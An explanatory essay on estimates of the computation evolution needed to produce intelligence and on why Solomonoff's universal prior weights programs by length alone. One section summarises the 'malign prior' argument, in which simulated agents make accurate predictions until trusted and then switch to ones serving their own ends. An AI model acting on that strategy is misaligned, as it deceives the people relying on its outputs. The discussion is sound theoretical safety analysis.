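# The computation evolution needed to produce intelligence, and why the universal prior does not charge for it

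## The question and the ideas it rests on

A short computer program can simulate a whole universe, and if that universe is large enough and runs for long enough, intelligent animals may evolve inside it. Running the program would take an enormous number of steps. On Earth, evolution needed hundreds of millions of years of animals with nervous systems to produce humans, and the program would have to simulate something comparable, along with the animals' surroundings. The universal prior, a rule for assigning probabilities that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964, weights each program by its length alone. A short program for a universe with evolved intelligence therefore keeps its full weight however many steps it takes to run.

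The claim has an empirical part, how much computation evolution took to produce intelligence, and a mathematical part, whether the universal prior really applies no penalty for that computation. The mathematical part is close to a matter of definition, while the empirical part depends on estimates with very wide margins. People disagree most about whether anything troubling follows from the two together.

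### Programs, their length and their running time

In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealized computer, now called a Turing machine. It has an endless tape of symbols, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine uses its current internal state and the symbol under the head to find the rule that specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning they can do whatever any other Turing machine would do when given an encoded description of it. A program here is the string of bits given to a universal machine. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory could grow without limit.

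Program length is the number of bits in the program, and running time is the number of steps the machine takes to output the data. Either can grow with little or no change in the other, as an example from *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) shows. A one-line loop of a few dozen characters can print one thousand 9s. A program that prints a random thousand-digit number is much longer, though it prints no more digits, because a random number has no pattern that would allow a shorter description and the program has to contain the digits themselves. Changing the loop's limit from 1000 to 1000000 adds three characters to the program and makes it print a thousand times as many digits.

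Much more extreme cases come from the Busy Beaver game, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962. In one version, the goal is to find the machine with a given number of states that runs longest from a blank tape and still halts. For machines with five states and two symbols, Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025) proved in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* that the record is 47,176,870 steps. There are 16,679,880,978,201 machines of that size, so 44 bits are enough to specify any one of them. Specifying a six-state machine takes 56 bits by the same count. The best six-state machine found so far runs for more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. That number is a tower of powers of two (2 to the 2 to the 2, and so on) whose height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. A laptop can finish the five-state computation in moments, but no physical process could ever complete the six-state one, even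 though it takes only 12 more bits to specify.

Champions like these are rare, and their computations look nothing like a universe, but they show that a few dozen bits can produce a computation of almost any size. No computable formula caps the running time of halting programs by their length. If one did, we could run any program up to the cap and, if it had not stopped by then, conclude that it never would. Turing proved that no general procedure can decide whether a program halts.

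Program length also depends on the choice of universal machine, since a computation that takes a short program in one language may need a longer one in another. Switching machines changes lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, the size of a translator between the two. That number can be large, so Rathmanner and Hutter assume a "natural" machine with no arbitrary strings built into it, though they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of natural.

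### Predicting by weighting programs

Suppose someone has seen the digits 0101 and wants to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method, universal induction, starts with every program that the chosen machine can run. It gives each program a weight that halves with every additional bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. One can think of the weight as the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. The method then discards programs whose output contradicts the data. The probability of a given next digit is the share of the remaining weight that belongs to programs that output that digit next.

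Three programs with invented lengths illustrate the procedure. An 8-bit program prints 0 forever, a 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The 8-bit program starts with the largest weight, but observing 0101 rules it out. The 10-bit program has eight times the weight of the 13-bit one, because each of the three extra bits halves the weight. The next digit is therefore 0 with probability 8/9. If it is 0, the 13-bit program is ruled out too.

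Suppose further that the 10-bit program takes 10^100 steps to print each digit, while the 13-bit program takes one. The answer is still 8/9, because the calculation depends only on each program's length and what it eventually prints, not on how many steps it takes.

Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, because some programs keep running without printing anything and there is no general way to find out whether they ever will. Practical predictors can at best approximate it. Its definition already assumes that every program has had all the time it needs, so leaving running time out of the weights is less strange than it first sounds.

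### Why a program might simulate a whole universe

A method for predicting digits becomes connected to simulated universes when we ask what the shortest program for real data would look like. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu (2020) considers predicting what a particular person will type next. One program simulates the person and their immediate surroundings. Others simulate the whole Earth, the whole universe from its beginning, or a different universe whose inhabitants have some reason to simulate ours.

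If the universal prior penalized computation steps, it would strongly favor the small local simulation over a simulation of the whole universe. But it penalizes only program length, and the local simulation may well need the longer program. That program has to describe a person and a room, down to the arrangement of the person's brain, whereas the laws and starting state of the universe may be simple enough to write down briefly. The person's complexity then emerges as the universe program runs, which takes more steps but doesn't make the program longer.

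However, the program must also contain an output rule that specifies where and when in the simulated universe to read off the data. This rule has to locate one person's keystrokes in all of space and time, and Xu expects it to be very complicated. He suggests, as a guess, that the program simulating the universe might still be the shortest.

Xu guesses that a program for a universe able to give rise to goal-directed beings needs between 10 and 1,000 bytes. His favorite example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and on how many of its eight neighbors are alive. Programmers have written these rules in a handful of bytes in some languages, and Xu's estimate also allows for a starting pattern and an output rule. The starting pattern is the weak point of the estimate. He supposes that an 8-by-8 square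 of cells would be enough, because patterns of 10 or 12 live cells can grow without limit or, in a related system, copy themselves, but copying is far short of intelligence. Still, even 1,000 bytes is far smaller than the million bytes or so of observations that he thinks anyone using the prior for an important decision would already have fed into it.

Large numbers with short descriptions help keep such programs short. Xu points out that a program that does something 2^10 times can be shorter than one that does it 2^9 − 1 times, because 2^10 is easier to specify. Similarly, an output rule that begins reading at an extremely late time need not be much longer than one that begins at once, if that time has a short description. Xu mentions Busy Beaver numbers as a source of such descriptions.

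The idea of universes as short programs is older than Xu's post. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything*, Jürgen Schmidhuber imagined a "Great Programmer" whose program runs every computable universe, switching among them so that each keeps advancing. This programmer "does not worry about computation time", and the inhabitants of a universe do not know how many instructions go into one moment of their lives. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber adds that the program for all the universes is extremely short, while most individual universes have very long shortest descriptions. To make predictions, however, the program also needs an output rule that picks out one place in one universe, and the bits for that rule count in full toward the program's length.

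### How the question arose

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior may be "malign", and Xu's post develops his argument more fully. According to the argument, some short universe programs contain evolved agents with goals of their own, which the literature calls consequentialists. Some of these agents work out that their universe has simple laws, and that somebody in another universe may be using the universal prior to make decisions. They then try to control whatever an output rule would read. They supply accurate predictions for as long as this keeps their program from being ruled out, then switch to predictions that serve their own ends. The argument has prompted a good deal of discussion, including the post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, which opens with its author's admission that the argument never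 made sense to them.

It matters to this argument that the universal prior does not penalize running time, because the agents need time to evolve and then to study physics, spread through their universe and simulate other civilizations. A prior that reduced a program's weight for every step might leave such programs with almost none. The claim examined here, that the computation needed for evolution does not count against a universe program, is narrower than Christiano's conclusion. It could be true even if the agents fail for some other reason, for instance because they cannot find out where the output rule reads, or because a program without agents predicts the same data in fewer bits.

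### Three amounts of computation

People who ask how much computation it took to produce intelligence may mean any of three amounts, which differ greatly.

One is the computation that animals' nervous systems performed. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate, the evolution anchor, puts this at about 10^41 FLOP between the first neurons and modern humans. (A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication.)

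Natural selection acts on whole animals that find food or starve, so anyone who wanted to rerun evolution on a computer would have to simulate bodies, terrain, weather, predators and prey as well as nervous systems. How much computation this adds depends on how crude the simulation can be while still selecting for the same abilities. Simulating an ocean at video game quality might take little computation compared with simulating the brains of the fish in it, but tracking every molecule of the ocean would take far more than the brains.

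A universe program has no such shortcuts. It runs all its physics, which for a universe like ours includes the interior of every star, the dust between the galaxies, and the billions of years before the first cell. The number of steps this takes is the program's running time. If a prior penalized time, this is the only one of the three amounts it could penalize.

Seth Lloyd's *Computational capacity of the universe* estimates that all the matter in the universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations on about 10^90 bits so far. That number of operations is about 10^79 times the evolution anchor. Quantum mechanics limits how many elementary operations a physical system can perform per second, in proportion to its energy. Lloyd therefore multiplied the energy of all the matter within the horizon (the region from which light has had time to reach us) by the age of the universe and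 divided by Planck's constant. He also reads the result as the least computation a quantum computer would need to simulate the whole universe accurately.

The comparison is loose because Lloyd's elementary quantum operations are not FLOP, and an ordinary computer would probably need vastly more steps than a quantum computer to simulate quantum physics. The 10^120 figure is also not a minimum for universe programs in general. Another universe might be smaller or have physics that takes less computation to simulate, or it might have to be much larger than ours before intelligence appeared anywhere in it.

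The evolution anchor is useful as a lower bound on a program's running time. A program that runs the physics of a universe also performs all the computation done by the brains inside it. If agents elsewhere need about as much evolution as humans did, a program that contains them runs for at least roughly 10^41 steps. Including the computation for the environment raises this bound by an amount that depends on how much of the environment evolution needed.

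## Counting the computation done by nervous systems

The figure of 10^41 FLOP comes from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), which estimates how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI" (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Because evolution had already produced human intelligence, Cotra took the computation evolution used as one of several points of comparison. She estimated that computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons appeared by the computation that all the nervous systems alive at a typical moment perform each second.

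### From worms to 10^41

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra reasons that the first nervous systems appeared around the time animals split off from other organisms with complex cells. TimeTree, a website that collects estimates of when groups of species diverged, dates that split to about 6 × 10^8 years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounds to 10^16.

She bases her estimate of the computation per second on nematodes, a phylum of mostly tiny worms. A blog post on wild animal populations gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22 for the number alive at any time, and Cotra uses the middle value, 10^21. She credits each worm with 10^4 FLOP/s. She supports that number only by noting, in a footnote, that *C. elegans*, a well-studied nematode about a millimeter long, has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. Multiplying 10^21 worms by 10^4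 FLOP/s gives 10^25 FLOP/s for the whole population, or 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

The step from 7,500 synapses to 10^4 FLOP/s seems to follow a rule that Open Philanthropy had already applied to human brains. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Scott Alexander's blog that summarizes Cotra's report, explains the rule. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and handling one signal probably takes about one FLOP, so the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s. By the same rule, a worm with 7,500 synapses performs 7,500 FLOP/s, or roughly 10^4.

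### Why tiny animals set the total

On these numbers, nematodes together do slightly more computation than humans. A human brain does 10^11 times as much computation as a nematode's nervous system, but there are slightly more than 10^11 nematodes for every person. Cotra multiplies 7 × 10^9 people by 10^15 FLOP/s and gets 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s for humans, compared with 10^25 FLOP/s for nematodes.

Humans became this numerous only recently, though, whereas Cotra thinks the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed about the same size. Human brains have therefore done far less of the computation over evolutionary history. About 100 billion people have ever lived, according to a summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research organization that studies trends in AI. Cotra estimates that one brain performs 10^24 FLOP in its first 32 years. If all of those people had lived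 to 32, their brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP altogether, a millionth of the evolution anchor.

This is why Cotra models the typical animal of the past as a nematode. Astral Codex Ten goes further than she does, calling all other animals basically a rounding error. She interprets the wild-animal numbers to mean that today the animals with very few neurons and the animals with the largest brains perform roughly comparable amounts of computation. She also notes that her 10^25 FLOP/s omits every other kind of animal whose nervous system is about as small as a nematode's or smaller, so a fuller count would be somewhat higher.

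She calls the typical animal the "average ancestor", using "ancestor" loosely. The evolution anchor covers every animal that had neurons, and the direct line of descent to humans accounts for only a small part of it. Most of the animals in her total were distant cousins of humans, as today's nematodes are.

### How far off each factor could be

Using 600 million years or a billion makes little difference to the estimate. Cotra dates the first neurons to 6 × 10^8 years ago, but a few lines later she writes of about a billion years of evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, took the billion years to be her figure. A billion years is 3 × 10^16 seconds. Without rounding, the total is 2 × 10^41 FLOP for the shorter period and 3 × 10^41 for the longer one, a small difference compared with the other uncertainties.

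The population estimate could be off by more. The number of nematodes is uncertain by a factor of ten either way, and the estimate is for the present. Cotra assumes the population was similar hundreds of millions of years ago, which is plausible, but she gives no evidence for it. Elsewhere in the report she supposes that our ancestors collectively performed 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s instead of 10^25, which would make the total about three times smaller. Astral Codex Ten also reaches 10^41 FLOP, but with 10^20 animals at 10^5 FLOP/s each. That is ten times fewer animals than Cotra assumes and ten times more computation per animal, so the differences cancel.

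Most of the uncertainty is in the computation per animal. Nervous systems don't do floating-point arithmetic, so an estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a worm means that a computer running at that speed could reproduce whatever matters about the worm's nervous system, and people can reasonably disagree about what matters. For the human brain, Cotra's colleague Joe Carlsmith gave a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, a factor of a hundred either side of the 10^15 that she uses. If the same margin applies to worms, evolution's total could be from 10^39 to 10^43 FLOP.

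Cotra also names two things she left out, both of which would raise the total. Cells with some of the abilities of neurons existed before true neurons did, and their evolution may have been part of what was needed to produce intelligence. For early animals with very few neurons, simulating their DNA properly might take more computation than simulating their nervous systems. She writes that she has "not investigated these estimates very thoroughly" and expects that more research could easily improve them. She spent less time thinking about this hypothesis than about any other in her report.

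### An earlier count of neurons

Eight years before Cotra, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012) made a similar calculation with different animals. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, they asked whether engineers could create human-level intelligence by running evolution on a computer. An evolutionary algorithm produces variants, tests how well each one performs and breeds from the best. Testing usually takes the most computation, and for intelligence it probably means simulating how each variant's brain develops, learns and thinks. They therefore counted neurons instead of organisms. Bacteria and similar single-celled organisms number more than 10^30 today, but they have no neurons to simulate.

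Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, which dominate the biomass of land animals. About 10^19 are alive at a time. A honeybee has just under a million neurons, an ant 250,000 and a fruit fly 100,000, while most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. To err on the high side, they assumed every insect has as many neurons as a fruit fly, which makes 10^24 neurons in total. They multiplied this by ten to cover birds, reptiles, mammals and the tiny crustaceans called copepods. Before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with under 10^11 neurons each, so all human brains together had less than a ten-millionth of the 10^25 neurons.

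They assumed these 10^25 neurons had been active for a billion years, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. The remaining factor is the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends heavily on how detailed the simulation is. The table gives the figures they quote for four kinds of model and the resulting totals.

| Model of the neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Total over a billion years |
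|---|---|---|
| Treats whole systems of neurons as units | 1 to 10 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 FLOP |
| Very simple model of a single neuron | 1,000 | 3 × 10^44 FLOP |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the electric currents across the cell's membrane | 1.2 million | 4 × 10^47 FLOP |
| Divides each neuron into many compartments and simulates each of them | 10^9 to 10^10 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 FLOP |

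Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would have to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to do the whole billion years of computation in one year. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the totals are 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. The upper end agrees with the table, but the lower end is a thousand times smaller than the factors in their paper imply, and they don't explain why. Correcting it doesn't change their conclusion. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and they judged that even another century of steady growth in computing power would not reach the required speed.

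Cotra's 10^41 FLOP is slightly below the lowest total in the table. With the very simple model of a single neuron, Shulman and Bostrom's total is about 3,000 times hers, for three reasons. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so Cotra's 10^21 worms have about 3 × 10^23 neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's 10^25. Her 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, a thirtieth of their 1,000. The remaining factor of three comes from their longer period, a billion years.

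One calculation counts worms and the other counts mostly insects, but their neuron totals differ by only a factor of thirty, and part of that difference comes from Shulman and Bostrom's deliberate overcounting. The choice of neuron model matters far more, because it changes the estimated computation by ten orders of magnitude. Better surveys of wild animals would do little to narrow the range until we know how much of a neuron's inner workings matters for intelligence.

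### What the figure was for

Ahuja and Schmidt call the evolution anchor in Cotra's forecast a soft upper bound on the computation needed to train transformative AI. The reasoning is that researchers who know no better method can always imitate natural selection, and their version should be about as efficient as evolution was. On his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, accordingly placed the anchor at the "high end" of what might be necessary.

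Cotra's other anchors are lower. The smallest starts from the 10^24 FLOP that one human brain performs while growing up, which she adjusted upward by about three orders of magnitude because AI systems need far more experience than people do. The largest of these, about 10^38 FLOP, is her estimate for training a neural network somewhat larger than a human brain on skills that take months or years to show results. She gave the evolution anchor a probability of 10%, the lower anchors a combined 80%, and the remaining 10% to the possibility that training would take more computation than any anchor implied.

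This makes her about 90% confident that around 10^41 FLOP would be enough. That confidence assumes that Earth's history wasn't a lucky exception and that simulating the environment takes little computation, and critics have questioned both assumptions. AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach. In an essay that Astral Codex Ten discusses, he argued that evolution and AI researchers use computation in such different ways that the amount evolution used is no guide to the amount researchers will need. He pointed out that a human brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would forecast that AI will arrive once machines can draw 20 watts. His objection is a serious one for the forecast, but it doesn't affect the estimate of how much computation nervous systems did.

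Cotra's forecast gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2052. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, concludes that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and attributes the error mainly to her assumption about how quickly better algorithms would reduce the computation needed for training. The computation available for training, adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, grew 10.7-fold a year, while her model implied about 3.6-fold. The evolution anchor, which the retrospective misquotes as 10^45 FLOP, had little to do with the error.

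### Spending compared with need

Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the evolution anchor often confuse the computation evolution used to produce human-level intelligence with the computation people would need to produce it by a similar method. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP is for the computation evolution used. There are good reasons to think that a deliberate effort could use much less.

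Population size is the most obvious source of wasted computation. The number of worms in the soil depends on how many the soil can feed, and Cotra thinks populations were probably far larger than selection needed. If a thousandth as many animals would have been enough, evolution would have needed only 10^38 FLOP. Natural selection also tests intelligence poorly, because many clever animals die for reasons unrelated to their intelligence. An engineer could test directly for the desired abilities.

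Shulman and Bostrom add that intelligence is often a net disadvantage to an animal. It uses energy and can delay maturity, and where most animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection acts on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as the immune system's defenses against parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. They decline to estimate how much computation an engineer could save by avoiding all this, but say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. A saving of 25 orders can't apply to Cotra's figure, since it would leave 10^16 FLOP, about ten seconds of activity in one human brain at her rate. A saving that large makes sense only for the most detailed neuron models in the table, where much of it would come from leaving out the detail.

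AI provides some evidence. Cotra observed in 2020 that AI systems had made substantial progress on recognizing objects and controlling movement, abilities that animals evolved under strong selection, with vastly less computation than evolution had used. Her example of a large training run is AlphaStar, which DeepMind trained to play StarCraft using about 10^23 FLOP. By her estimate, animals' nervous systems together perform more than that every second. Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which Epoch AI puts at 17 orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. These comparisons somewhat overstate how much more efficient engineers are than evolution, because evolved brains designed both systems and wrote the text that PaLM learned from.

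A universe program runs all its physics, so it can't save computation in any of these ways. In a universe like ours, it would have to compute each neuron's behavior from the physics of the particles inside it, which takes far more computation than the most detailed model in the table. Shulman and Bostrom's highest total, about 4 × 10^51 FLOP, is therefore a better estimate than Cotra's 10^41 of the computation such a program would do for nervous systems alone, though it is probably still much too low.

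## Estimates from energy, molecules and the simulated environment

Cotra's 10^41 FLOP and Shulman and Bostrom's higher totals cover only nervous systems, not the bodies and surroundings that a rerun of evolution would also have to simulate. Several people have estimated how much these would add. Others have instead estimated how much computation the Sun's energy or the Earth's matter could have supported. The estimates range from a negligible addition to 10^60 FLOP.

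### The world around the neurons

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objected that nobody can work out how a neuron behaves without knowing what stimuli it receives from the animal's surroundings. Similarly, a computer running AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, has to keep track of the Go board as well as run the neural network. Sempere didn't know how much computation simulating a whole world would add, but he gave two machines as reference points. A home computer running Minecraft does about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s. A £1.2 billion supercomputer for weather forecasting does 6 × 10^16 FLOP/s, and its simulation would still leave out everything below the atmosphere.

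Misha Yagudin, who reviewed the post, suggested judging the estimate by how much computation the environment takes relative to the neurons. If it takes 10% as much, the difference is within the precision of the estimate. An equal amount would be concerning, ten times as much would make the estimate a mistake, and 10^10 times as much would make it a disaster.

Ahuja and Schmidt later calculated totals for Sempere's examples by assuming the computers run for a billion years. The Minecraft machine would perform 5 × 10^27 FLOP in that time. For the atmosphere, they used an older simulation on a Japanese supercomputer with a peak speed of 4.1 × 10^13 FLOP/s, which gives 4 × 10^29 FLOP, or more if the simulation has to cover the rest of the planet. The 4 × 10^29 FLOP is about four trillionths of the evolution anchor's 10^41 FLOP. Sempere's faster weather computer would perform about 2 × 10^33 FLOP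 in a billion years, which is still a fifty-millionth of the anchor.

If anything, Ahuja and Schmidt's figure for the atmosphere is too high for the model it is based on. That model needs about 4 × 10^16 FLOP to simulate a day of weather, so a billion years would take about 1.5 × 10^28 FLOP, nearly thirty times less than their figure.

The additions are tiny because neither program simulates a world in which animals could evolve. Minecraft computes the area around a player, and a weather model contains no food, predators or soil. Each of Cotra's 10^21 worms lives among particular grains and bacteria. If every worm needed its own Minecraft-sized world, simulating the environment would take 5 × 10^32 FLOP/s. Over 10^16 seconds, that comes to 5 × 10^48 FLOP, tens of millions of times the evolution anchor.

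One reader who replied to Sempere argued that simulating the environment could be feasible. If the neurons already take 10^25 FLOP/s, he reasoned, another 4 × 10^24 hardly matters, and that would provide about 10^10 FLOP/s for each of the Earth's 5 × 10^14 square meters. Each ten-meter square could then have 10^12 FLOP/s for its physics, roughly the speed of a high-end graphics card. Sempere wondered how the squares would stay consistent when things moved between them. The reader conceded that each worm would get only about 10^4 FLOP/s, and that giving each one a 10^11 FLOP/s card would add seven orders of magnitude. He doubted that the worms mattered so much, and thought a graphics card for every human-sized animal was closer to what evolution would need.

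Another reply questioned dividing the computation into neurons and environment. Simple organisms solve hard problems with cells that aren't neurons, such as those of the immune system. An estimate that adds up neurons, physics and graphics would omit this computation.

Elsewhere in her report, Cotra observed that programs that play video games use roughly as much computation as the games themselves, and thought it likely that running the AI would continue to take most of the computation. That seems reasonable for training AI on today's kinds of tasks, but it is weak evidence about an environment that has to reward every ability on the way from worms to humans. Jennifer Lin, whose review Ahuja and Schmidt summarize, pointed out that a rerun of evolution would need a complex world and also simulated bodies, with senses and muscles, to connect the brains to it. She thought this could take a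 significant fraction of the total computation but didn't estimate how much.

Sempere proposed finding the crudest world in which natural selection might still produce intelligence, then calculating how much computation it would take to run. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about fifteen hours on the first half and gave up. They considered three ways to simplify the world. Simulating only the detail that human senses can perceive would leave out microbes, which shaped human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer animals, and so fewer mutations. Skipping the long periods when little changed would require knowing which periods mattered. They also noticed that the answer would describe what people guess evolution could have managed with, rather than what it did.

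### Simulating every molecule

The blogger meanderingmoose, in *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* (2022), argued that a count of evolution's computation should include animals' whole bodies and their environment, not only their neurons. Counting brain activity makes sense when estimating the computation needed for learning within one person's life, because that activity changes the brain and makes the person more capable. Evolution changes DNA instead. What an animal learns affects the next generation's DNA only through the animal's survival and reproduction, as do its heart, its gut and the weather. Since DNA is a molecule, the blogger chose to simulate everything at the level of molecules.

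The calculation multiplies 10^28 atoms in a person by 10^10 people, then by 10^6 to allow for other life and the environment, which makes 10^44 atoms. At one calculation per atom per second for 10^16 seconds, the total is 10^60. The post gives 10^40 atoms and 10^70 calculations, which don't match its factors, and Ahuja and Schmidt treat the 10^70 as a typing error. The corrected total is 10^19 times the evolution anchor.

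One calculation per atom per second is far too few, as the blogger acknowledged. Atoms in a molecule vibrate so quickly that molecular simulations usually advance in steps of about 10^-15 seconds. A simulated second takes about 10^15 steps, with several operations per atom in each. This correction alone raises the estimate from 10^60 to more than 10^75. The computation needed for quantum-mechanical methods also grows faster than the number of atoms, because each atom affects the others.

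The blogger doesn't explain the factor of 10^6, but we can compare it with the mass of living things. Multiplying 10^10 people by 10^6 gives the matter of 10^16 people, or about 7 × 10^17 kilograms. *An Estimate of the Total DNA in the Biosphere* (Landenmark, Forgan and Cockell, 2015) puts the mass of all life on Earth at about 2 × 10^15 kilograms, so the blogger's total is about 350 times what is needed to cover living things. It is far too small to cover their surroundings, because the paper gives the volume of the Earth's waters as 1.4 × 10^21 liters, which weighs about 2,000 times the blogger's total.

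Ahuja and Schmidt object that many of the atoms had nothing to do with the evolution of intelligence. This is a good objection if the figure is meant to estimate how much computation an engineer would need, and the blogger agreed that nobody is likely to need 10^60 FLOP when we already have human brains to learn from. The objection does not apply when the figure is used for a universe program, which simulates the irrelevant atoms too.

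### How much computation sunlight could support

The AI forecaster Ege Erdil avoided the question of detail by starting from energy. In *do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* (2022), he used the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, to argue that about 10^45 FLOP is a safe upper bound on the computation evolution did. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that this minimum, which is given off as heat, is kT ln 2 at temperature T, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.4 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin.

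The Earth absorbs about 4 × 10^24 joules of sunlight a year and radiates almost exactly as much back into space. At 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of space, the Landauer limit is 3 × 10^-23 joules per bit. The Earth's yearly energy would therefore be enough to erase at most about 10^47 bits. Erdil then reduced this figure in four steps, which Ahuja and Schmidt lay out:

- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, and the limit is proportional to temperature, so the figure falls by a factor of 100.
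- A single FLOP probably takes evolution 100 to 1,000 bit erasures.
- Real physical systems use 10^4 to 10^5 times more energy than the limit.
- Most of the energy does nothing for evolution, which takes off another factor of 100 to 1,000.

Together these corrections lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude. Erdil's figure of 10^36 FLOP a year reflects a reduction of 11 orders of magnitude and gives 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The full range of his corrections gives 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

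The third correction attracted the most criticism. Some biological machinery works far closer to the Landauer limit. Kurian (2025), in *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe*, notes that RNA polymerase, the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, gives off only about 10kT per step, or about 14 times the limit. A commenter on Erdil's post argued that brains are also more efficient than they look, because a signal at a synapse does the work of many elementary switches and much of the brain's energy goes into its wiring. Erdil replied that the Landauer bound is very loose and that he had already allowed about five orders of magnitude for this. He preferred a loose bound because it is easier to defend for a process that nobody understands well.

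His corrections imply that a FLOP takes between 3 × 10^-15 and 3 × 10^-13 joules. This is consistent with the human brain, which uses 2 × 10^-14 joules per FLOP if it runs on 20 watts and performs 10^15 FLOP/s.

The method can't set an upper limit on the computation a simulation needs, because Landauer's limit applies to erasing information, and atoms moving according to the laws of physics don't erase any. So although a billion years of sunlight could power the erasure of only about 10^54 bits at 300 kelvin, this doesn't conflict with the molecular estimate of 10^60 calculations. Ahuja and Schmidt make a related point, that simulating a process may take more energy than the process itself. Erdil's 10^45 is best read as a bound on the information processing that organisms did, including in their brains.

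### A revision that seems to have lost a billion years

Ahuja and Schmidt tried to tighten Erdil's bound by replacing the Landauer limit with the efficiency of real organisms. The atmosphere and surface reflect about 29% of sunlight, and water vapor, dust and ozone absorb another 23%, so the average joule reaching the Earth surely supports less computation than a joule in a human body. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the energy available by the energy needed per FLOP. One version calculates the energy per FLOP by dividing the food energy a person uses per second by the brain's FLOP/s, and the other counts only the energy the brain uses.

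Their upper bounds are 2 × 10^40 FLOP for the food version and 6 × 10^40 for the brain version. Their best guesses are 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37. They concluded that someone who trusts the method might replace Cotra's 10^41 with about 2 × 10^40.

These numbers appear to be too low by about nine orders of magnitude. A brain that does 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts gets 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that efficiency, the 4 × 10^33 joules in a billion years of sunlight would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP. Counting the whole body's roughly 100 watts instead gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Working backwards, the best guesses correspond to about 2 × 10^24 joules, or half a year of sunlight. The Landauer limit result from the same source has the same problem. Its upper bound for the whole of evolution is 6 × 10^46, less than the 10^47 erasures Erdil started from for a single year.

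The most likely explanation is that the calculation never multiplies by the billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt published the work as a draft and warned that they hadn't fully checked it.

With the missing factor restored, their method gives higher upper bounds than Erdil's because it assumes that all the sunlight powers brains or bodies. Dividing by his factor of 100 to 1,000 for energy that does nothing for evolution leaves between 4 × 10^43 and 2 × 10^45 FLOP. This is close to his estimate but hardly independent of it. The energy calculations give no reason to go below Cotra's 10^41.

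### DNA and protein fibers

Landenmark and colleagues set out to measure the information in living things and estimated its processing speed as a by-product. They multiplied the number of cells in each major group of organisms by the typical size of its genome and found about 5 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA on Earth. Plants hold about two-thirds of it, microbes without cell nuclei, such as bacteria, hold most of the rest, and animals hold less than 1%.

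Cells use DNA by copying stretches of it into RNA, at around 30 bases a second. If all the DNA on Earth were being copied at once, life would process about 1.6 × 10^39 bases a second, which is 10^14 times the rate of Cotra's worms in FLOP/s. Nobody knows what fraction is active. In well-fed *E. coli* bacteria it is about a quarter of the genes, and it is probably much less in nature. The paper gives no total for the history of life, but multiplying its rate by 10^16 seconds would give about 10^55 operations.

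That rate is physically impossible, at least as an average. At RNA polymerase's 10kT per step, copying 1.6 × 10^39 bases a second would take about 7 × 10^19 watts, and the Earth absorbs only 1.3 × 10^17. The true rate must be at least 500 times lower, and tens of thousands of times lower if living things get only the small share of sunlight that Erdil allows. Most of this copying also keeps plants and microbes alive, so its relevance to evolving intelligence is unclear. Still, the estimate is a rough guide to how much goes on in living cells outside neurons, and the evolution anchor looks very small beside it.

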